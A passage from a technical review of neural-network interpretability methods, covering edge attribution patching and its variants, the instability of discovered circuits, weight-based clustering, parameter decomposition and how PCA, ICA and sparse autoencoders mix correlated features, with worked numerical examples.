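Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge in the graph with two forward runs and one backward pass for each pair of inputs. The run on the normal input gives every *e*, and the run on the altered input gives every *e*′. The backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives ∂L/∂*e* for every edge. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their average scores and keeps as many as the analyst wants. The formula resembles the earlier one for a neuron's contribution, but it compares the activation with its altered value instead of zero.

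The estimate is inaccurate when the metric is a curved function of the signal. If L = *e*², and the signal *e* is normally 3 but is altered to 1, the true change in L is −8, but the estimate is −2 × 6 = −12. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between the estimates and the true effects, with an R² of 0.27. The method also fails if the metric is the KL divergence from the network's normal output. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, before any swap, so every gradient is zero.

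Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand on two of three tasks. This test rewards methods for matching earlier researchers' circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, as Khakzar and colleagues did for neurons. It averages the gradient over steps from the altered input to the normal one, instead of starting from activations of zero. In the example with Y and Z, both signals rise together from 0 to 1. The output follows them until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest:

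| Method | Edge from Y | Edge from Z |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one edge at a time | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ACDC, testing Y first | Removed | Kept |

EAP-IG finds both routes, although its scores don't match the effect of swapping either one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports the same result in GPT-2, where three or more steps were enough to find highly faithful circuits on three tasks, but the scores still approximated activation patching poorly. A method can evidently pick a working set of edges without estimating each edge's effect well.

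### Circuits that change with the sample

All these methods average scores over a sample of inputs, so a different sample may give a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the scores vary across inputs in GPT-2 Small. When they calculated each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, but when they estimated it with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

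Suppose that two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and that each score's standard deviation equals its mean. If the scores are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in about 36% of samples of 100 inputs, but in only about 0.014% of samples of 10,000 inputs. If the cut-off falls between the two edges, the circuit changes each time they swap places.

Méloux and colleagues then extracted circuits repeatedly from GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three tasks. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original inputs with replacement, so each omitted some inputs and repeated others. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers:

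| What changed | Average Jaccard overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same general kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap averages at least 0.8 over 100 bootstrap samples.

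The settings mattered even more than the sample. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must give a later year than the one in the prompt, one configuration selected 28 edges and another selected 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet had similar errors of 19% and 20%. Because they differed in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Variation among such poor circuits is unsurprising and gives little information about how the model does the task.

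These results also don't show whether a unique circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. The circuit in the example with Y and Z is non-identifiable, because both routes would fit equally well however many inputs were tested.

A better estimate does reduce some of the instability. Wu and colleagues argue that EAP-IG weights its gradients incorrectly. It gives every step along the path the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during that step. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the activation's change during the same step, a quantity called conductance:

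EAP-IG: (*a*_K − *a*₀) × (1/K) Σ *g*ₖ

CEAP: Σ *g*ₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ),

where *a*ₖ is the activation at step *k*, *g*ₖ is the gradient there and K is the number of steps. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and rises to 2 during the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives 2 × (3 + 1)/2 = 4. CEAP gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which is the amount that the activation's movement actually adds. Wu and colleagues prove that when separate branches simply add up, conductance always ranks them by their true effects, while EAP-IG may not.

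They tested both methods on four models and three tasks, drawing four samples of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. The improvement supports their argument about the weights, but it does not remove the differences between prompts. When they extracted a circuit from GPT-2 Small for each subject–verb agreement sentence, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups.

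### Circuits tested outside their own dataset

An average over both groups of templates would produce one circuit, and its faithfulness might not reveal the mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such a mixture deliberately. They combined addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on each task:

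| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit carries out a single mechanism.

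Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote several variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two or in the passive instead of the active voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A transfer failed if the imported circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain:

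| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. A failure may also be small, because it only has to exceed noise to count. Some failures were large, such as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When transfer works in only one direction, the two variants may use partly different mechanisms, or one may need everything the other needs and something more.

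Rai and colleagues recommend clustering the inputs by their edge scores before averaging, then finding one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which an analyst still has to check by testing each circuit on the other clusters.

### Different edges, one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that differ in their edges, but they drew a different conclusion. Each of their prompts repeated a five-token sequence, and the model had to copy the token that had followed it earlier. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the tokens came either from one of four word-frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

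In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this difference meant that the model processes rare and common words differently. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on the band they came from (by 0.756), so they were not specific to that band. The researchers call the apparent difference phantom specialisation.

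In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the common core. Circuits from separate datasets within a band also worked equally well on each other's data. A further test did not depend on ACDC because it used the full model. Transplanting the model's internal state from a sentence in one band into a sentence from another made it give the first sentence's answer at least 94% of the time, the same rate as for transplants within a band.

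The method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

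The circuits were not fully interchangeable in the main experiment. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry mostly reversed, but circuits still transferred broadly between bands.

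### One task, 15,840 specifications

Mahale varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (indirect object identification) fixed. Before the main run, he publicly committed to an analysis plan whose options all came from published code. They included six ways of scoring edges, 22 combinations of replacement value and altered input, two prompt variants, five random samples, four metrics and three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size. Multiplying these gives 15,840 specifications. A seventh scoring method would have brought the total to 18,480, but its code failed on this task.

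No circuit met the thresholds for 8,279 specifications, which left 7,561. Specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, failed 0.3% of the time, while those using sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone, failed 78% of the time. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the surviving circuits instead of the planned quarter.

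A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement names the part of the network where the behaviour mainly occurs and how widely it spreads. These are the counts:

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 | 8.5% |
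| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 43.6% |

Two specifications chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine claims. If the claims named only the location, they would still differ in 57.3% of pairs (1 − (0.479² + 0.085² + 0.436²) ≈ 0.573).

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Some of this low overlap comes from differences in size. There were 2,492 circuits with 10 edges and 2,692 with 5,000 or 10,000, so 23% of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with one of the larger ones. The overlap in those pairs can't exceed 10/5,000, or 0.2%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

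Size also affects the split between early and late layers. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other claim about large circuits has enough entries. More than half of the early placements therefore come from circuits that contain almost a third of the network's edges. Even a random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and feed-forward block, so calling one part of such a large circuit dominant may not mean much. The early and late locations are also compatible in one respect, since in the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, the heads that detect the repeated name must come before the name movers that depend on the result.

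Mahale recognises the problem with size. When size is held fixed, claims about location alone differ in 27.1% of pairs, still above the preset limit of 20%. Standardising the metric, the most influential of the planned choices, lowers the original rate of disagreement from 73.2% to only 59.4%. Standardising the random sample lowers it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

When circuit size was fixed, claims from the discovered circuits differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. When all sizes were pooled, they differed more often than claims from random circuits, 73% compared with 68%. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the network that the pooled comparison did not show.

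This preprint has one author and covers one small model, one task and one software library. All its circuits came from gradient-based scoring, so it did not test ACDC. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

### Do the circuits compute the same thing?

If his circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Mahale tested this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p* with the agreement *q* expected by chance:

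κ = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time on average, but kappa was 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones the other got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated, contrary to the one-mechanism view.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% in their four larger models, but their circuits were also much more accurate, which could explain the apparent contradiction. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of inputs, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of inputs. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. The four models' average accuracies range from about 88% to 96%, so the agreement alone is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Better evidence is that circuits and internal states transfer between bands.

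The low kappa is also limited as evidence against a single mechanism, because accuracy in Mahale's study ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and circuits that barely work would not be expected to fail on the same sentences. In the copying study, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC ones reached at most 15% accuracy in the four larger models, so gradient-based scoring may need many more edges to capture a mechanism. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were usually right. That is harder to reconcile with one mechanism, although with so few errors kappa depends on a small number of sentences.

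The two studies also varied different things, so each could be right about the case it tested. One changed the words and kept the method fixed, while the other changed the method, including the altered inputs that define which difference a circuit has to explain.

A direct test would apply both sets of measurements to the same circuits. The analyst would take equal-sized circuits from different specifications, keep those that pass the strict faithfulness test, and compare their logit differences sentence by sentence. If the circuits share one mechanism, the differences should rise and fall together, and the edges found in most of the circuits should work nearly as well as any complete circuit. If they use separate mechanisms, those common edges should do little alone, and disabling one circuit's own edges in the full network should leave the other able to produce the answer. Bayat Makou and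 colleagues acknowledge that only targeted ablations of several circuits could establish whether a network contains independent routes. Neither study includes such ablations for the tasks in dispute.

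## Pathways defined by the weights

Fiacco and colleagues object that grouping units by their weights alone can't reveal pathways, because co-activation appears only when the network runs.

The weights alone cannot identify pathways that consist of co-firing units, because which units fire together also depends on the input. Suppose that every question in a sample contains a semicolon and no other sentence does. Units C and D of the six-unit network then always fire together on that sample, but nothing in the weights reflects this. The weights might still reveal groups of units with distinct functions, a separate claim that researchers have tested.

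### Cutting a graph of weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a network into a graph with units as nodes. A link joins two units in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. A connection that excites a unit therefore counts the same as one that suppresses it equally strongly. For K groups of units, the normalised cut is

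n-cut = Σₖ cut(k) / vol(k),

where cut(k) is the total strength of the links that leave group *k*. To get vol(k), the analyst adds up the link strengths of each unit in the group, so links inside the group count twice. A low n-cut means that most of the link strength stays inside the groups.

In the six-unit network, with the output as a seventh node, the links are A–E (strength 2), C–E (1), D–F (10), E–output (1) and F–output (1). Unit B has no links, so it drops out. The best division into two groups separates D and F from A, C, E and the output. It cuts only the F–output link, so its n-cut is 1/21 + 1/9 = 0.16. Dividing by vol(k) makes the method less likely to cut off single units. For example, separating C from the rest also cuts a link of strength 1, but its n-cut is 1/1 + 1/29 = 1.03.

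Checking every division is impossible in a large network, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. They compute the matrix I − T⁻¹W, where W holds the link strengths and T has each unit's total link strength on its diagonal. The eigenvectors with the K smallest eigenvalues give each unit K coordinates, and strongly linked units tend to have similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then uses these to group the units.

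### Same function, different graph

The graph can change even when the network's behaviour does not. For any positive number *c*,

ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*).

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. If F is a ReLU unit and *c* is 1/10, the D–F link falls from 10 to 1 and the F–output link rises from 1 to 10. The best division now groups the output with D and F and has an n-cut of 0.19, while the original division now has an n-cut of 1.39. Correlations between units stay the same, because multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number does not affect them.

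When Filan and colleagues trained some networks to have a low n-cut, training could have lowered it just by rescaling units, so they held the length of each hidden unit's incoming weights, including the bias, at √2. They describe this step only for those networks, so the groups in their other fully connected networks may depend partly on the scales that training happened to produce.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

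Filan and colleagues tested whether training produces clusters by dividing each network into 12 groups and comparing its n-cut with those of 50 shuffled copies, or 100 for the ImageNet models. Shuffling rearranges the weights within each layer without changing their sizes. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. Pruning removed 90% of the weights during further training.

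| Network | Trained n-cut | Average shuffled n-cut | Networks below every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with a penalty on absolute weights and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, with pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
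| VGG, CIFAR-10, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |

All six ImageNet models had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. But the small convolutional networks and some of the regularised ones were less clusterable than their shuffles, so clustering is common but not universal. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had similarly mixed results with 320 shuffles. Every network trained on images of clothing was more clusterable than all its shuffles, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 was, and five of the ten were less clusterable than every shuffle.

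The clusters are also weak, even when a network differs reliably from its shuffled versions. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside it. For the digit networks with dropout and pruning, this share was 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Clusters therefore appear along with learning, not from training alone. But random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so clusters aren't evidence that a network has divided its task into parts that people would recognise.

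### Do the clusters have functions?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the functions of clusters directly in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They applied spectral clustering to graphs of weights and to graphs of squared rank correlations between activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

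One test measured importance by switching a group off and recording the drop in accuracy. Another adjusted an image to maximise the group's total activation. If one image can strongly activate all the units in a group, they probably respond to related features.

For each test, Hod and colleagues turned a group's rank among the random groups into a percentile *p*, with low values for the best groups, and averaged −ln *p* over all groups. Random groups would give about 0.98, and groups that always ranked first would give about 3.7. When they clustered each network as a whole, the results were:

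| Network | Importance: weights | Importance: activations | Shared image: weights | Shared image: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

Weights alone can identify groups that matter more and respond more coherently than random ones. This is evidence against a broad reading of the claim by Fiacco and colleagues, although testing these groups required running the networks. Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between weights and activations, but in the CIFAR-10 network, activations were much better at finding units that share an image. Similar scores don't show that the two graphs produce the same groups.

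The score can be high even if only some groups stand out. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average importance of the weight-based groups was 0.68, on a scale where 1 means no difference from random groups. The groups also rarely specialised in particular classes, since switching one off usually affected the classes more evenly than switching off random units did. An analyst looking for a "dog" pathway would therefore have little reason to expect it among these groups.

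### Dividing weights instead of units

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the units, so several parts can use the same polysemantic unit. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for parts such that

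θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each part has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can span several layers. Training has three objectives:

- **Faithfulness:** the parts should add up to the original weights. Unlike the faithfulness of a circuit, this concerns the weights and not the behaviour.
- **Minimality:** a few parts should reproduce the output on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, keeps the top *k* and penalises the difference from the original output.
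- **Simplicity:** each active part should involve few layers and have low rank. A rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ is the simplest case, because it reads one direction, *v*, and writes one direction, *u*.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network stores five features in two hidden numbers, so each feature should have its own part, one column of the weight matrix. The recovered columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, but only 89% of their length. With 40 features in ten hidden numbers, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two parts in the smaller network, because its matrix has rank two.

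Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a part for each function, and switching off half the parts did little harm as long as the parts for the active inputs stayed on. Some parts also carried a piece of a second function. This happened more often when Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons over two layers, although APD still found parts that spanned both layers.

### Testing which parts an input needs

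APD is hard to use on larger networks because every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst also has to choose *k* in advance, and gradients can misjudge a part's importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A small trained function predicts how much each input needs each part, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

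*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with *g* = 1 stays fully on, while a part with *g* = 0 can take any strength from off to fully on. Training penalises changes to the output and high values of *g*, and it also requires the parts to add up to the original weights.

Reducing each part by a random amount reveals parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that removes them together. Reducing them by different amounts changes the output, which shows that the output for that input depends on both.

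The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones. But each part it finds belongs to a single matrix, so the analyst has to combine parts to get a pathway that spans layers. In the test networks, the correct combinations were already known.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the most damaging strengths that the predicted needs allow. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also penalises parts that many inputs need. If *n* inputs fully need a part, the extra penalty is proportional to *n* log₂(1 + *n*).

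This penalty helps separate functions that could share a rank-one part. In the six-unit network, the connections from A to E and from C to E could form one part, because both write only to E. Suppose that, of 100 sentences, 10 contain negations and 10 are questions, with one sentence in both groups. A merged part would be needed for 19 sentences, with an extra penalty of 82. Separate parts would be needed for 10 sentences each, with a total extra penalty of 69, so the penalty favours separating them. If the 100 sentences instead came equally from the four original types, the penalty would be 469 for one part and 567 for two, which favours merging them.

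How often negations and questions occur together can therefore affect whether negation gets its own part. All of these methods divide the weights, but they use data to decide which parts each input needs, so they only partly contradict Fiacco and colleagues.

### From test networks to language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its layers, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 9,970 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

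Many parts had recognisable roles. For example, two parts in the second layer worked together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have split them up. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster parts across matrices but rarely used it. Instead, they traced connections between parts with attribution graphs.

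The decomposition is only approximate. With every part on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts that each token supposedly needed, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. After 20 steps of the search for damaging strengths, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.3, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts could still ruin the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps.

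According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), parameter decomposition has been demonstrated at scales of up to about 100 million parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small, a model of about that size, and single matrices from two larger models. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone can't show which one the model uses. Their method, ASPD, therefore links each part to a learned activation feature that determines when the part is on. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the whole model's predictions.

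To test whether the parts were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated one part and one example from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. These are the results for one matrix from each model:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
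| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 43% | 25% | 24% |

The results suggest that VPD doesn't scale easily. However, Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on single matrices, while its developers decomposed a whole model. In GPT-2 Small, ASPD also found parts that match roles in the indirect-object circuit. Removing two parts from one of the S-inhibition heads greatly weakened that head's attention to the repeated name.

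However, ASPD's objective does not require the parts to add up to the original weights, so ASPD relies even more on the inputs than APD or VPD do. If an analyst applied it to the six-unit network using the four original sentences, it could omit the connection from D to F, which has the largest weight in the network, without any error, because none of the sentences contains a semicolon.

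## How the decomposition changes which correlations appear

Fiacco and colleagues (2019) note that any dimensionality reduction method could in principle be used to extract pathways, and they leave comparing the methods to future work. The choice of method can determine whether an attribute appears to have its own pathway, even in a network with four units.

### Four units and two attributes

Suppose an analyst records four units on 400 sentences. Let *n* be +1 if a sentence contains a negation and −1 if it doesn't, and let *q* be +1 for a question and −1 for a statement.

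| Sentence type | Number | *n* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 110 | +1 | +1 |
| Negated statement | 90 | +1 | −1 |
| Plain question | 90 | −1 | +1 |
| Plain statement | 110 | −1 | −1 |

Each attribute is +1 and −1 equally often, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The correlation between the two attributes is therefore the average of *n* × *q*, which is (220 − 180)/400 = 0.1. Units 1 and 2 always equal *n*, and units 3 and 4 always equal *q*, so an ideal method would return these two pairs.

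PCA uses the covariance matrix S. Each unit has a variance of 1, and its covariance is 1 with its twin and 0.1 with each unit in the other pair (dividing by the number of inputs for simplicity). If the loadings *w* are ½ on all four units, every entry of S*w* is ½(1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.1, which is 2.2 × ½, so these loadings form a component with a variance of 2.2. Loadings of ½, ½, −½ and −½ form another, with a variance of 1.8. The total variance is 4, so the two components account for 55% and 45% of it.

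The scores on the first component are *n* + *q*, and those on the second are *n* − *q*. Their correlations with negation are

(1 + 0.1)/√2.2 = 0.74 and (1 − 0.1)/√1.8 = 0.67.

The correlations with questions have the same sizes, but the second is negative. Each component therefore correlates strongly with both attributes, although every unit in the network tracks only one.

If ICA whitens these scores and rotates them by an angle θ, the kurtoses of the two new components add up to

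4.04(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) − 6.

The total is furthest from zero at 45°, so ICA chooses that angle. The first component's correlation with negation is then (0.742 + 0.671)/√2 = 0.999, and its correlation with questions is (0.742 − 0.671)/√2 = 0.05.

This is the symmetric version of ICA, which estimates all the components together. Another version finds them one at a time. Its first component has the lowest possible kurtosis, −2, when it equals one of the attributes exactly, and its second must be uncorrelated with the first. Which attribute the first component equals depends on where the search starts.

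Grouping correlated units is simpler. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1 links each unit only to its twin, and averaging each pair recovers *n* and *q* exactly. The arbitrary signs in this table make the correlations positive where possible:

| Method | Pathway | Correlation with negation | Correlation with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| ICA, symmetric | 1 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
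| ICA, symmetric | 2 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| ICA, one at a time | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ICA, one at a time | 2 | 0.00 | 0.995 |
| Averages of correlated units | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Averages of correlated units | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All four methods preserve the same information. An analyst could recompute every activation in the matrix from either pair of scores, so variance explained is no basis for choosing between them. PCA and ICA differ here only by a rotation and a change of scale.

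The choice of rotation also matters in real models. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied PCA and ICA to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They analyzed seven languages separately, using independently trained embeddings with 50,000 words per language and 300 numbers per word, and then used translated words to match the components across languages. The ICA components matched closely and had similar meanings, such as first names or plants, while the PCA components matched less well. ICA components also matched better than PCA components between simple word embeddings and the activations of BERT. Agreement between separately trained models is good evidence that ICA's rotation is less arbitrary than PCA's, but it doesn't show that any of the models uses the components.

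### Keeping too few components

An analyst who kept enough components to explain half the variance would keep only the first principal component, which explains 55%. This single pathway correlates at 0.74 with both negation and questions, so it would appear to serve both. ICA gives the same result if PCA first reduces the data to one component, because a single component cannot be rotated.

The mixed pathway also explains more variance, which is what PCA maximizes, than any single component that tracks only one attribute. A pathway equal to *n* would explain all of the variance in units 1 and 2 and 1% of the variance in units 3 and 4, or 50.5% of the total. The sum of the two attributes explains 55%.

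The result also depends on the sign of a weak correlation. Suppose the sample had 90 sentences of each type where *n* and *q* agree and 110 of each type where they differ. The correlation between the attributes would then be −0.1. The difference would have a variance of 2.2 and the sum 1.8, so the difference would replace the sum as the first component. The single remaining pathway would correlate at 0.74 with negation and −0.74 with questions. An analyst who had seen a pathway "for negations and questions" would now see one that distinguishes between them. If the true correlation were 0.1, about 16% of samples of 100 sentences would show this reversal because their correlation would be negative.

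Sparse autoencoders can mix attributes in the same way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single learned feature on artificial activations made from two known features. When the known features were independent, the autoencoder learned only the more common one. When the second was active in 20% of cases where the first was active and 10% of cases where it wasn't, the autoencoder learned a mixture of both. Reversing those percentages made it subtract the second feature instead. The correlations in these two cases are about 0.13 and −0.11, nearly as weak as those in the four-unit example.

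A stronger penalty on activity removed the mixing when the correlation was positive but not when it was negative. An autoencoder with two features learned both correctly in either case, which confirms that the shortage of features caused the problem.

To look for the effect in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to autoencoders already trained on Gemma-2-2b and continued the training. If the existing features had absorbed parts of missing ones, their directions should shift along those of the new features. They shifted more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

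The number of features that may be active at once has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active features learned the known ones. When the limit was five, the autoencoder mixed correlated features, and none of its learned features was entirely correct. It still reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary did under the same limit, with an average squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore select the wrong dictionary, just as choosing by variance selects the sum rather than negation in the four-unit example.

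In a language model, nobody knows the right number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how closely the learned directions align, since mixed features tend to share parts. In two language models, probes that used only a few features worked best when about 200 features were active, while many published autoencoders allow fewer than 100. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, their measure barely changed over a wide range, so they recommend it for ruling out bad settings rather than for choosing an exact number.

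### Keeping too many components

ICA returns as many components as the analyst requests, up to the number of dimensions in the data. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) points out that if the data have fewer real sources than components, some of the components will contain only noise. Requesting extra components is safer with PCA because the earlier ones stay the same.

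In the four-unit example, the activations vary in only two directions. If each unit also had a tiny amount of random noise, an analyst could extract a third component. Whitening would give it a variance of 1, like the others, so its scores would look just as large. Across 400 sentences, its correlation with either attribute would typically be about 0.05 in magnitude, as large as the smaller of the two correlations that symmetric ICA gives for each real pathway.

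### Changing the scale

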